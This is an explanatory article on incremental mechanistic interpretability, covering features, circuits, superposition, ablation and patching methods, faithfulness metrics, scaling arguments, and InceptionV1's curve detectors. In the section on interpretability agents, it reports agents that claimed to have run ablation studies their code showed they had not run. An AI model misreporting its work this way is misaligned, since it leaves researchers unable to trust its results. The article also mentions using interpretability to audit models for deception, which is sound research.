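# Incremental interpretability: explaining small parts of a neural network first, compared with explaining the whole model

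## Features, circuits and what it means to understand part of a network

Incremental interpretability is a strategy for finding out how a neural network computes its answers. Researchers explain one small part of the network to a high standard, then extend the explanation to the parts connected to it. The strategy is an alternative to explaining the whole model at once. Both approaches belong to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal computations relate to its behaviour. The field exists because nobody writes the program that a trained network runs. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

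### Weights, activations and neurons

A neural network takes in numbers that represent an image or text and passes them through a sequence of layers to produce an output. Each layer is made of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is called the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the numbers 3 and 4 has an activation of 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. Activations change with the input, while the weights, which make up nearly all of a network's parameters, stay fixed once training ends.

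Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next.

Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, for instance from a name early in a sentence to the position where the model predicts the next word. Blocks of neurons, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, then transform the information at each position separately. Both kinds of component add their output to a running total, called the residual stream, that later layers read. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what each component contributed to it. At the end, the model turns the total into a score,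 or logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's binary code, the activations to its memory, and individual neurons, or combinations of them, to its variables. Someone who reverse engineers a program has the instructions but no variable names, and has to work out what each location in memory stands for. The comparison also gives a reason to study the weights, even though testing the model is much easier. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to a language model, but the weights are a finite description of what the model does on all of them.

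### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve at a given angle or a person's name. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is an essay mostly about InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It treats features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The simplest direction is a single neuron.

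The definition of a feature is unsettled. If a feature has to be something people can put into words, the definition excludes features that humans lack concepts for. If any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's activations can be decomposed, and concedes that this is fuzzy. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with it.

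A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a car-detecting neuron whose inputs include a wheel feature, with positive weights at the bottom of the neuron's field of view, and a window feature, with positive weights at the top. In language models, the nodes of a circuit may be attention heads, whole MLP blocks or single neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the same neuron at two positions in the text as two nodes. These differences make it hard to compare the size of a circuit of twenty heads with that of a circuit of two hundred neurons.

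Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle property that the three share. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention heads can also have several unrelated roles.

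The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can carry three features if each feature is an arrow on a plot of one neuron's activation against the other's, with 120 degrees between arrows. When one feature is active, measuring along its arrow gives 1 and measuring along each of the others gives −0.5, an error that disappears if a later neuron turns negatives into zero. When two features are active together, each measures only 0.5, so the scheme works well only if features seldom occur together. Larger spaces can hold many more features, because a space with *n* dimensions has only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. InceptionV1 may be an example of superposition. It builds a clean car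 detector in one layer, then spreads the car feature in the next layer over neurons that mostly detect dogs, and cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons formed even though there were enough neurons to give every feature its own. Researchers also disagree about how poorly neurons serve as units, and Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits as small as those built from specially extracted features. Anyone who wants to explain one part of a network first needs to know what counts as a part. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the components do, and validating the descriptions. If validation fails, the description may be wrong, or the researcher may have divided the network in the wrong places.

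### Removing and swapping components

Researchers test a description by intervening on the network. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component to see what changes. A component always has to output something, so removing it means replacing its output with another value, and there are three common choices for that value.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, though. If a neuron's activation is near 5 on every input, later layers have adjusted to that, and a sudden zero can disrupt computations that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question.
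- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activation over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation substitutes the activation that the component had on some other input, usually repeated over many such inputs. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, this averages the effects of many replacements, where mean ablation inserts one averaged activation.

The choice of ablation method affects what the experiment can find. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve whatever the inputs share. Its clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the right answer is available. At each position in a string, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The only useful information carried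 by one of the network's connections is the positions of the characters. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the program, so the connection belongs to the circuit. Resample ablation swaps in the positions from another string, which are identical, so the connection looks dispensable. Neither result is a mistake, and the paper concludes that the best circuit for a set of inputs is undefined until the researcher also specifies the ablation method.

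Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another to test what that activation causes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher then repeats this for every component of interest. Because both prompts are in English and ask for a location, patching between them does not reveal the components that handle the language or the type of question. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would reveal the ones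 that handle language.

The direction of copying also affects what the experiment tests. Copying an activation from the intact run into a run on an altered prompt tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose a component C fires only when both A and B do. Restoring A alone does not restore C, because B is still wrong, but breaking A alone stops C. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough and breaking A alone does no harm. Real models contain arrangements of this second sort. Some attention heads do little until a researcher ablates another head, and then replace much of its effect, about 70 percent in a measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda quote. Ablating one component can therefore understate its importance.

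### The faithfulness ratio

These interventions make it possible to grade a proposed circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Faithfulness is how closely the explained part, run alone in this way, reproduces the behaviour of the full model. The usual formula, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopt for their benchmark of interpretability methods, is:

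faithfulness = (score of circuit alone − score with everything ablated) ÷ (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

The score is commonly a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. In an invented example, the full model's logit for "Rome" is 5 points higher than its logit for "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt. With every component ablated, the difference is still 1, perhaps because "Rome" is the more common answer in the data. The circuit alone gives a difference of 4, so its faithfulness is (4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.75. A faithfulness of 0 would mean that the circuit scores no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 would mean that it matches the full model's score.

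The ratio can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 0.20 and 3.48 for two circuits that handle sentences that initially mislead the reader. Scores above 1 can arise when the ablation removes components that make the answer less likely. A good average can also hide bad individual results. If, again with invented numbers, the full model scores 4 on each of two prompts, the baseline scores 0, and the circuit scores 1 and 7, then the circuit's average is 4 and its faithfulness is a perfect 1, even though it is far off on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread of this kind in a much-studied circuit of the language model GPT-2 small, and they urge researchers to look at the worst case as well as the average.

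A circuit should be small and complete as well as faithful. Size matters because the entire network is always a perfectly faithful circuit of itself. Arora and colleagues measure completeness with the same ratio as faithfulness, but they ablate the circuit and keep everything else, so a complete circuit should give a value near 0. If the rest of the model in the Colosseum example still gave "Rome" a lead of 3, the value would be (3 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5, and half the behaviour would come from outside the circuit. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour.

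The ratio measures how well the components were chosen, but it doesn't test the explanation of what each component does. A researcher could list heads that score a perfect 1 without understanding how they work.

### Three tests of a fully understood network

Olah sets a stricter standard in *Interpretability*, written for a 2021 call for research proposals by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The text offers three ways to define "fully reverse engineer" precisely.

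The induction test requires a theory of what every neuron does (or every feature, if neurons are the wrong units), which the researcher checks layer by layer, as in a proof by induction. The researcher assumes the theories for one layer are correct and shows that the weights then produce the features claimed for the next layer. For example, if layer four contains wheel and window detectors, the researcher checks whether the weights combine them into a car detector in layer five. The input needs no theory, so if every step holds, the theories for all the layers hold. Olah adds that the same procedure could verify certain claims about a model's safety.

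To pass the parameter test, a theory must explain every weight. For example, the weights from the wheel feature to the car feature are positive at the bottom because cars have wheels at the bottom. People can easily make up reasons after seeing the weights, so ideally the theory would predict weights that nobody had looked at yet, or the effects of changing them. Olah grants that the effects are often messy, even in a part of the network that is fully understood.

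In the handwriting test, the researcher writes the network's weights by hand, using only the theory. Vague theories are more likely to fail this test than the others, because a description like "detects something like fur" doesn't specify numbers. But a handwritten network might do the same job differently from the original, so success shows that the theory is good enough to produce a working network but leaves some doubt about whether the original works that way.

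All three tests also apply to a part of a network, and Olah judged that researchers had roughly passed each of them for the circuits that detect curves in InceptionV1. No one had done so for any non-trivial network as a whole. When the induction test is applied to a part, the chain can begin at the edge of that part instead of at the network's input, with assumptions about the features that enter there. The explanation is only as reliable as those assumptions until someone explains the neighbouring part too. The understood region is the part of the network that has a tested explanation. Coverage is the share of a network or its behaviour that an explanation accounts for. It needs a stated measure, because the shares of neurons, parameters and loss can be very different.

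### A chapter or a summary

A network too large to understand all at once has to be simplified, and Erik Jenner's *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* distinguishes two ways to do it, both named after mathematical terms. A subset keeps some elements of a collection and drops the others, while a quotient keeps all of them but groups together those that are alike in some respect. A chapter of a book is like a subset because it gives the exact wording of one part and leaves out the rest. A summary is like a quotient because it covers the whole book without giving the exact wording.

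In a network, the subset approach explains some components exactly, and usually predicts behaviour well on a narrow range of inputs. The quotient approach describes the whole network approximately, and predicts some properties of the output on many inputs without predicting any output exactly. One quotient explanation is that an image classifier first finds edges and curves, then combines them into objects. A quotient explanation has to describe the algorithm the network uses, not just a simpler formula that gives similar outputs. Jenner says the analogy is loose, and a commenter on the post argued that a broad model of a network also looks like a subset, because it holds only within some range of inputs.

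The distinction is still the best way to separate the strategies that researchers pursue. The incremental strategy explains a subset of the network to a standard like Olah's, then enlarges that subset. Top-down description takes a quotient, a high-level account of what the whole model represents or does that doesn't explain its parts. Whole-model decomposition uses one automatic procedure to split all of a model's activations or weights into simpler components. The procedure is most often a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Decomposition comes closest to what Jenner calls a very fine-grained quotient. It covers the whole model, but researchers still have to explain the components it produces.

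The two strategies can converge on a full explanation as the subset grows to include the whole network and the quotient is refined until it is exact. Jenner's example is a small network trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), where researchers started from the parts and eventually explained nearly everything the network does. The strategies can also help each other before either is complete. A rough account of a large model might show which region deserves close study, such as one that reasons about human psychology rather than one that handles simple perception, and close study of a few neurons can show whether that account is right. Jenner thought that combining the strategies would achieve more than either alone, and that most research at the time focused on subsets.

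## Why start with small parts, and the objections in principle

In the 2021 request for proposals that contains the three tests, Olah asked for research that maps a network's parameters to algorithms people can understand. As a starting point, he preferred a rigorous account of one narrow aspect of a model to a looser account of entire models. Projects also had to use methods that apply to standard networks, could plausibly lead to a full understanding, and don't need drastically more human effort as models grow.

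The aim was to let auditors catch safety problems that nobody had thought to test for. Olah's example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Researchers who examined its neurons found some that respond to pregnancy, parental status and mental health, at a time when research on bias in machine learning mostly covered gender and race. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah said that about 5 percent of CLIP's last layer deals with geography, which Olah would never have predicted. Researchers who search a model only for the concepts they expect will miss the others.

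### Footholds and foundations

Olah's first reason for starting small is that features are easier to understand once you understand the features connected to them. For example, someone who has identified InceptionV1's wheel and window detectors already has much of what they need to interpret its car detector. If people keep doing this, and if humans can understand every feature, they will eventually explain the whole network. Olah admits that the second condition is a big assumption. In 2021, the furthest anyone had got was explaining about 30 percent of InceptionV1's neurons.

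Explaining parts of one network can also help explain others, because many features and circuits recur. Image models trained on buildings and scenes develop many of the same early features as models trained on cats and dogs. The overlap shrinks in later layers, where the animal models have dog features and the building models have features for the angle from which a building is seen. So existing explanations are most useful near a new model's input, and its more sophisticated features may still need explaining from scratch.

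The reason Olah stressed most in the interview was that starting with small parts helps researchers avoid mistakes. Neural networks are easy to misunderstand, and a plausible description of one may have little to do with what the network computes. If the part is small enough, whether a description is correct becomes a question of basic mathematics and logic. Olah called this an "epistemic foundation" and compared it to the axioms of mathematics. Researchers wouldn't have to phrase every claim in terms of circuits, but they could reduce a disputed claim to circuits and check it. A result about a small circuit can also be solid enough to answer sceptics. Olah had in mind, among others, a respected colleague who had once dismissed all interpretability research as "bullshit".

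Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers who start with small parts struggle later to build up to an understanding of large networks. The request for proposals calls this the main weakness of the approach.

### Replacing a piece

In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (November 2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered that the field was held back by a lack of good understanding of anything, rather than by good methods that scaled badly. In the worst case, he argued, engineers could later automate the literal steps a human takes to understand a network, probably efficiently enough for the largest models. He thought it more likely that each careful explanation would teach researchers something about how to do the next one, until they knew enough to write a scalable algorithm. He called these off-the-cuff thoughts from a non-expert.

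The comments also propose testing whether researchers understand a piece of the network well enough to replace it without making the network perform worse. The best example at the time was a handwritten substitute for InceptionV1's curve detectors, which recovered about half of the performance lost when researchers zeroed the originals. Christiano thought recovering half was weak evidence of understanding. Zeroing a neuron may do so much damage that even a crude substitute recovers much of the loss. For example, if a neuron's activation stays close to 5, replacing it with the constant 5 would repair most of the harm done by zeroing it, without requiring any understanding of the neuron. A substitute that matches the original's performance is much better evidence that researchers understand what they replaced.

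Christiano's test is looser than Olah's handwriting test in two ways. The substitute can be any efficient function of the earlier neurons, so nobody has to set individual weights by hand. The researcher may also look at the original repeatedly and study where the substitute diverges from it. These allowances make full performance easier to reach, but someone then has to judge whether the researcher understands the substitute.

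Christiano also had doubts about the programme. Curve detectors might be among the easiest circuits in an image model to explain, and replacing a randomly chosen neuron could be much harder. Moving to larger models might hide this problem, because their most interpretable parts get easier to understand while their least interpretable parts get harder. Researchers who choose their own examples could then report better and better results while getting further from explaining the whole model. Christiano would count the programme as failing if researchers had explained many small circuits but the work was getting no easier and they were learning nothing general from it. Christiano would then want them to turn to scalability.

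### The gap in size

The largest circuit anyone had carefully explained by 2021 had about 50,000 parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is about 20 million times as large.

Olah thought that scaling up the existing circuits approach was more plausible than people assume, though not the most promising option. One reason was repeated structure. Many curve detectors are rotated copies of each other, wired together in the same way, so understanding one is enough to understand them all. Symmetries of this kind can simplify circuits in early vision by a factor of up to 50. The same reduction in the trillion-parameter model would leave 400,000 circuits instead of 20 million.

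That calculation is optimistic, because the 50,000-parameter circuit is the one where symmetry produced the 50-fold saving. Explaining it took an effort closer to that of explaining 1,000 unrelated parameters. If the large model had no such symmetry, it would contain a billion pieces of 1,000 parameters each. The figure of 20 million is right only if the whole model is as repetitive as early vision, and 400,000 also requires a second saving just as large.

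Another way to reduce the work is to explain only the parts that matter for safety. Olah imagined researchers finding that social reasoning takes place in 0.1 percent of a model. They could then search only that part for signs of deception.

| What needs explaining | Circuits of 50,000 parameters | With a further 50-fold saving |
|---|---|---|
| All of a trillion-parameter model | 20 million | 400,000 |
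| 0.1 percent of it | 20,000 | 400 |

Olah also suggested that society might pay for 1,000 auditors if the stakes were high enough. If, for illustration, one auditor needed a month per circuit, 1,000 auditors would take about 1,700 years to cover the whole model, or 33 years with the second saving. The 0.1 percent would take them 20 months, or less than two weeks with that saving. So human labour could plausibly cover a small region but not an entire model. Somebody would still have to find the region and show that the other 99.9 percent of the model does no social reasoning of its own. The estimate also leaves out the connections between circuits and the possibility that small errors add up across parts.

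Olah was also optimistic because stronger models often have cleaner features. A weak model may lack the capacity to form the right abstractions and so mix several things together in one feature. Cleaner features would reduce the time needed to explain each circuit, but not the number of circuits.

### Agents that explain circuits

In 2021 Olah saw automation as a fallback. Proposals for it combined immature ideas about alignment with immature ideas about circuits, so they could fail in many ways. By 2026 researchers could test automation, because language models could now plan experiments, write the code and interpret the results.

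In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The agent used activation patching and other standard tools to work out a role for each component, making about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations came reasonably close to the published ones but usually didn't match them perfectly.

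The agreement was weak evidence of research ability. Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the circuits, and it could guess others from superficial cues. A version that was given a fixed set of results and couldn't design experiments did about as well as the full agent. Some of the published explanations were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token (a word or word-piece), but Haklay and colleagues found that this token received the most attention in only 42 percent of their examples.

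In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced the memorisation problem by testing agents on 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. The best agent assigned 79 percent of components to the right one of five categories. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44 percent. The agents did worse at describing in words what each component does, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The agents also explained a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters, and the best of them got 8 of its 10 components right.

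In both experiments the researchers told the agent which components belonged to the circuit, and most of the 84 circuits were tiny, averaging two components. Even so, the results support Christiano's prediction about labour. An agent can repeat a 14-step investigation hundreds of thousands of times, and newer models are more capable than the ones in these experiments.

It is harder to know which explanations to believe. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed, and that failures were more common in testing, where plans were incomplete, code didn't run or questions were left unresolved. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they hadn't. The speaker argued that automation won't advance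 the field until evaluation is partly automated too. Christiano's replacement test would help, because a simple program can measure whether a substitute preserves performance, whoever wrote it. But an agent could pass with a substitute that no human can follow, because the test measures only performance.

### Parts that make sense only in context

Starting with small parts assumes that a small part has an explanation of its own. Christiano suspected that many neurons are "complicated messes" involving unfamiliar concepts, and that a neuron often makes sense only alongside many others. The comments compare a neuron to a transistor in a computer, which contributes to so many activities that it is odd to ask which one it represents.

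In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the standard methods of neuroscience to study a simulation of the chip that ran Atari games. They had advantages that no brain researcher has, including a complete wiring diagram and a record of what all 3,510 transistors were doing at every moment. In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game.

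The transistors belong to simple general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add numbers. Donkey Kong happened to need one of these parts while starting up and the other games didn't, so a naive researcher might conclude that a transistor in it was specific to Donkey Kong. Recording the transistors' activity was just as misleading. Five of them seemed to respond strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none had any direct connection with it.

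The experiment shows the risk of ablating components, seeing a behaviour disappear and naming the components after that behaviour. It is weaker evidence against explaining small parts carefully, because engineers understand the chip by learning how transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form the unit that does arithmetic. Jonas and Kording thought that isolating a single computation, or knowing in advance that chips contain adders, would have given more meaningful results. One standard they mention for understanding a part is being able to replace it with a synthetic one, which is close to Christiano's test.

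But engineers designed the chip in modules, and nobody designed the modules of a neural network, if it has any. When a neuron makes no sense alone, it is natural to explain a group of neurons together, but without modules the group may keep growing until it includes most of the network. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested clustering neurons so that different groups share little information, so a researcher could understand one group at a time. How well this works depends on how modular trained networks are. Christiano's fallback was to give up on simple explanations of neurons and aim for an algorithm that people fully understand and that achieves the same loss.

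### Weather, Go and short explanations

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the bottom-up approach is a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections produce behaviour that a few components wouldn't show. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability should also start with a model's high-level properties.

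They also argue from the difference in length between a model and its explanation. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. They suggest that if such a short description captured what the model does, engineers could have built a far smaller model. Short descriptions also tend to leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers are.

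Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, had made a similar argument about networks and brains. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. People have tried for centuries to distil the game into books, but any short list of rules leaves out others that matter a great deal. Recognising objects seems to be similar, because it depends on countless particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. A network that encodes such facts can't be much simpler than the facts themselves. Lillicrap and Kording recommended studying the architecture, the objective and the learning rule instead, because these can fit in under 100 lines of code.

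These arguments make a short summary of an entire model unlikely, but they are a much weaker objection to the incremental strategy, which doesn't need one. An explanation of a network could be enormous as long as each part is short enough to follow, just as people can read and check any article in an encyclopedia without holding the whole encyclopedia in mind. The length of the explanation then determines how much labour is needed, and the numbers for that are given above. The point about rare cases applies, if anything, more strongly to top-down descriptions, because they leave out detail, while an exact explanation of a part includes its rare cases.

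Researchers also don't yet know how far networks can be compressed. In one case, the 50-fold saving in early vision, they found a much shorter description by looking closely. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of image networks, notes that only certain sets of weights perform well and argues that simpler descriptions of what those weights have in common seem to exist. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that someone may one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. The learning rule is easier to understand, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular network has picked up a dangerous behaviour from its data.

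Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the field's track record is very poor. Some of their examples support Olah's case for rigour. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning on one set of sentences appeared to mean something else on another. Checking claims against the weights is meant to catch this kind of error. A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, is a more awkward example for Olah. Researchers worked intensively for months to find the components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

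The comparison with weather and biology doesn't settle whether to start with small parts or large-scale structure. Olah also expected networks to have large-scale structure, like the tissues and organs of a body, and wanted to study it. A doctor treating a heart problem can ignore the foot, but looking at heart cells helps to check a theory about heart tissue. Olah's disagreement with Hendrycks and Hiscott is largely about whether anyone can trust a large-scale account before a small-scale one exists.

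### The difficulty of finding circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) raise a mathematical objection in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They study, among other problems, how to find a set of neurons, within a size limit, that gives the same output as the full network on a single input. A researcher can easily check one candidate set by running it, but a network with only 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 10³⁰.

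Finding the smallest circuit that matches a network on one input is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method that always solves such problems, and a fast method for one would solve all the others. The problem is still hard if the network is shallow or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem belongs to a class that experts believe is even harder. This may explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail elsewhere.

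The proofs cover every possible network, including contrived ones, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it. A better reply is that the incremental strategy can avoid the hard problem, which is to search a whole network for the smallest circuit behind a behaviour. A researcher who starts from one neuron, reads the weights coming into it and moves on to its neighbours isn't looking for the smallest circuit. The resulting explanation may include unnecessary parts, but it can still be correct.

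Researchers who do need to search can set a weaker requirement for the circuit. Suppose a program removes neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The full network gives the right output and an empty one presumably doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron breaks the behaviour. The program can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the range it searches. The circuit left just before that removal works and contains at least one neuron it needs, but it may also contain a great many useless ones. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal, and they think popular automated methods succeed mainly at finding circuits of this kind.

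*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how much larger a quasi-minimal circuit can be than the smallest one. Its toy network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and six components that compute *b*, *a*, *a*, *a* XOR *b*, *a* XOR *b*, and 0. (XOR gives 1 when an odd number of the values it combines are 1.) The network combines all six with XOR, so the duplicates cancel and the output is *b*.

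- The first five components together are quasi-minimal. They give *b*, and removing the first one breaks them, but most of the others are padding.
- The first three are locally minimal, which means that removing any one of them breaks the circuit. Removing the second and third together does no harm, though, because they cancel.
- The second and fourth give *a* XOR *a* XOR *b*, which is *b*, and no smaller part of this pair works.
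- The first component alone also gives *b*, and it is the smallest circuit.

The last two circuits are both correct and share no components, so a researcher could explain one perfectly without knowing about the other.

Hadad and colleagues also address the problem of circuits that fail on new inputs. They join a circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other. The proof covers every input in a continuous region around the chosen examples, including untested ones. Stronger guarantees that a circuit is minimal require more of these checks. For a network with 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about ten, while finding a locally minimal one can take on the order of a million. The experiments used standard vision models from verification research, and the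 guarantees hold only for images close to the chosen examples.

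## Curve detectors in an image classifier

The first full case of the incremental strategy is the Circuits project, which a team at OpenAI began publishing in March 2020. Most interpretability research at the time looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues instead asked what researchers would find if they spent thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and their connections. The team worked mainly on InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

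The essay makes three claims:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks, and researchers can study them rigorously and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

Olah and colleagues deliberately made the claims speculative. They followed the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839, two of them right and one badly wrong. The evidence was weakest for universality. The team had noticed a couple of simple features recurring in several image models, which they described as anecdotal evidence. The strategy could still work if universality were false, but researchers might then have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

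### Ten neurons

The project's most thoroughly tested example is a family of ten neurons in the fifth of InceptionV1's 12 main layers. Each responds to curves at a particular angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Because InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, it applies each neuron's weights at every position in the image, so one neuron can detect a curve anywhere.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose to study curves because curves might settle a disagreement about what neurons detect. Nearly everyone accepted that networks detect edges, but many researchers doubted that single neurons detect ears or faces. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges. They are also easy to draw, and only a few layers separate the curve-detecting neurons from the pixels.

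The team wanted to show that the neurons respond to curves and not to something that appears alongside them. They also wanted to show that the neurons respond to many kinds of curve, have no second function, and together detect curves at every angle.

For the first point, the researchers used feature visualization. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase one neuron's activation, so everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron respond more. The program produced curves every time, even when the researchers set it to make the images as varied as possible.

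An image designed to excite a neuron may not resemble what the neuron usually responds to, so the team also studied how one of the ten, 3b:379, behaves on ordinary photographs. It is active in about 11 percent of cases. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, but the activation came from the curves in those pictures. The researchers could trace this because a neuron's total is a sum, which let them calculate what each earlier neuron had contributed.

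Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand according to whether they contained a suitable curve, without seeing the neuron's activations. Nearly all the images that activated the neuron strongly contained one. Weak activations are far more common, and many came from images in which Cammarata had seen no curve. The team argued that it makes sense to weight activations by their size, because a strong activation affects the rest of the network more than a weak one. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 1 on each of 90 images and 90 on one other image, that one image supplies half the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of 3b:379's total activation.

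The researchers attributed the remainder to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that activated the neuron. They had some evidence for this, since many of the supposedly curveless images turned out to contain faint curves. After looking at hundreds of pictures, though, Cammarata was seeing afterimages and couldn't tell which faint curves were real. Still, 55 percent is a modest figure for such a closely studied neuron, and the neuron could have a minor second function.

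Some simple drawings of curves produced activations 24 standard deviations above a curve detector's average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker activations, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. When they rotated a photograph that activated one curve detector, that detector's activation fell and the activation of the next detector in the family rose.

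The drawings also revealed two flaws. Barely visible changes to a curve could shift an activation by several standard deviations. The ten neurons also cover the angles unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues thought "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, helped fill these gaps.

The team expected to understand the family of curve detectors in a week but spent months on it, which sounds discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a whole network this way. The researchers replied that they had understood the basics at first glance, and that the main function of most families is just as easy to identify. They spent the months on details and proof. Their answer is fair if first impressions are usually right, but the reason for starting small was that plausible first impressions of neural networks are often wrong.

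### How the weights build a curve

Testing a neuron's responses shows what it detects, but explaining how it does so requires examining the weights. InceptionV1 detects curves in stages. Neurons in the first layer respond to edges at particular angles. The next layers combine these edges into lines and small, crude curves, and the curve detectors in the fifth layer combine those into full curves.

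The last of these steps is the easiest to interpret. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early curve detector in the fourth layer to each full curve detector in the fifth, with one weight for each relative position in the image. When the two neurons detect curves at the same angle, the large positive weights trace out a curve on the grid, and the weights around them are slightly negative or close to zero. So the full detector adds up evidence only from short pieces of curve that lie where a longer curve would pass.

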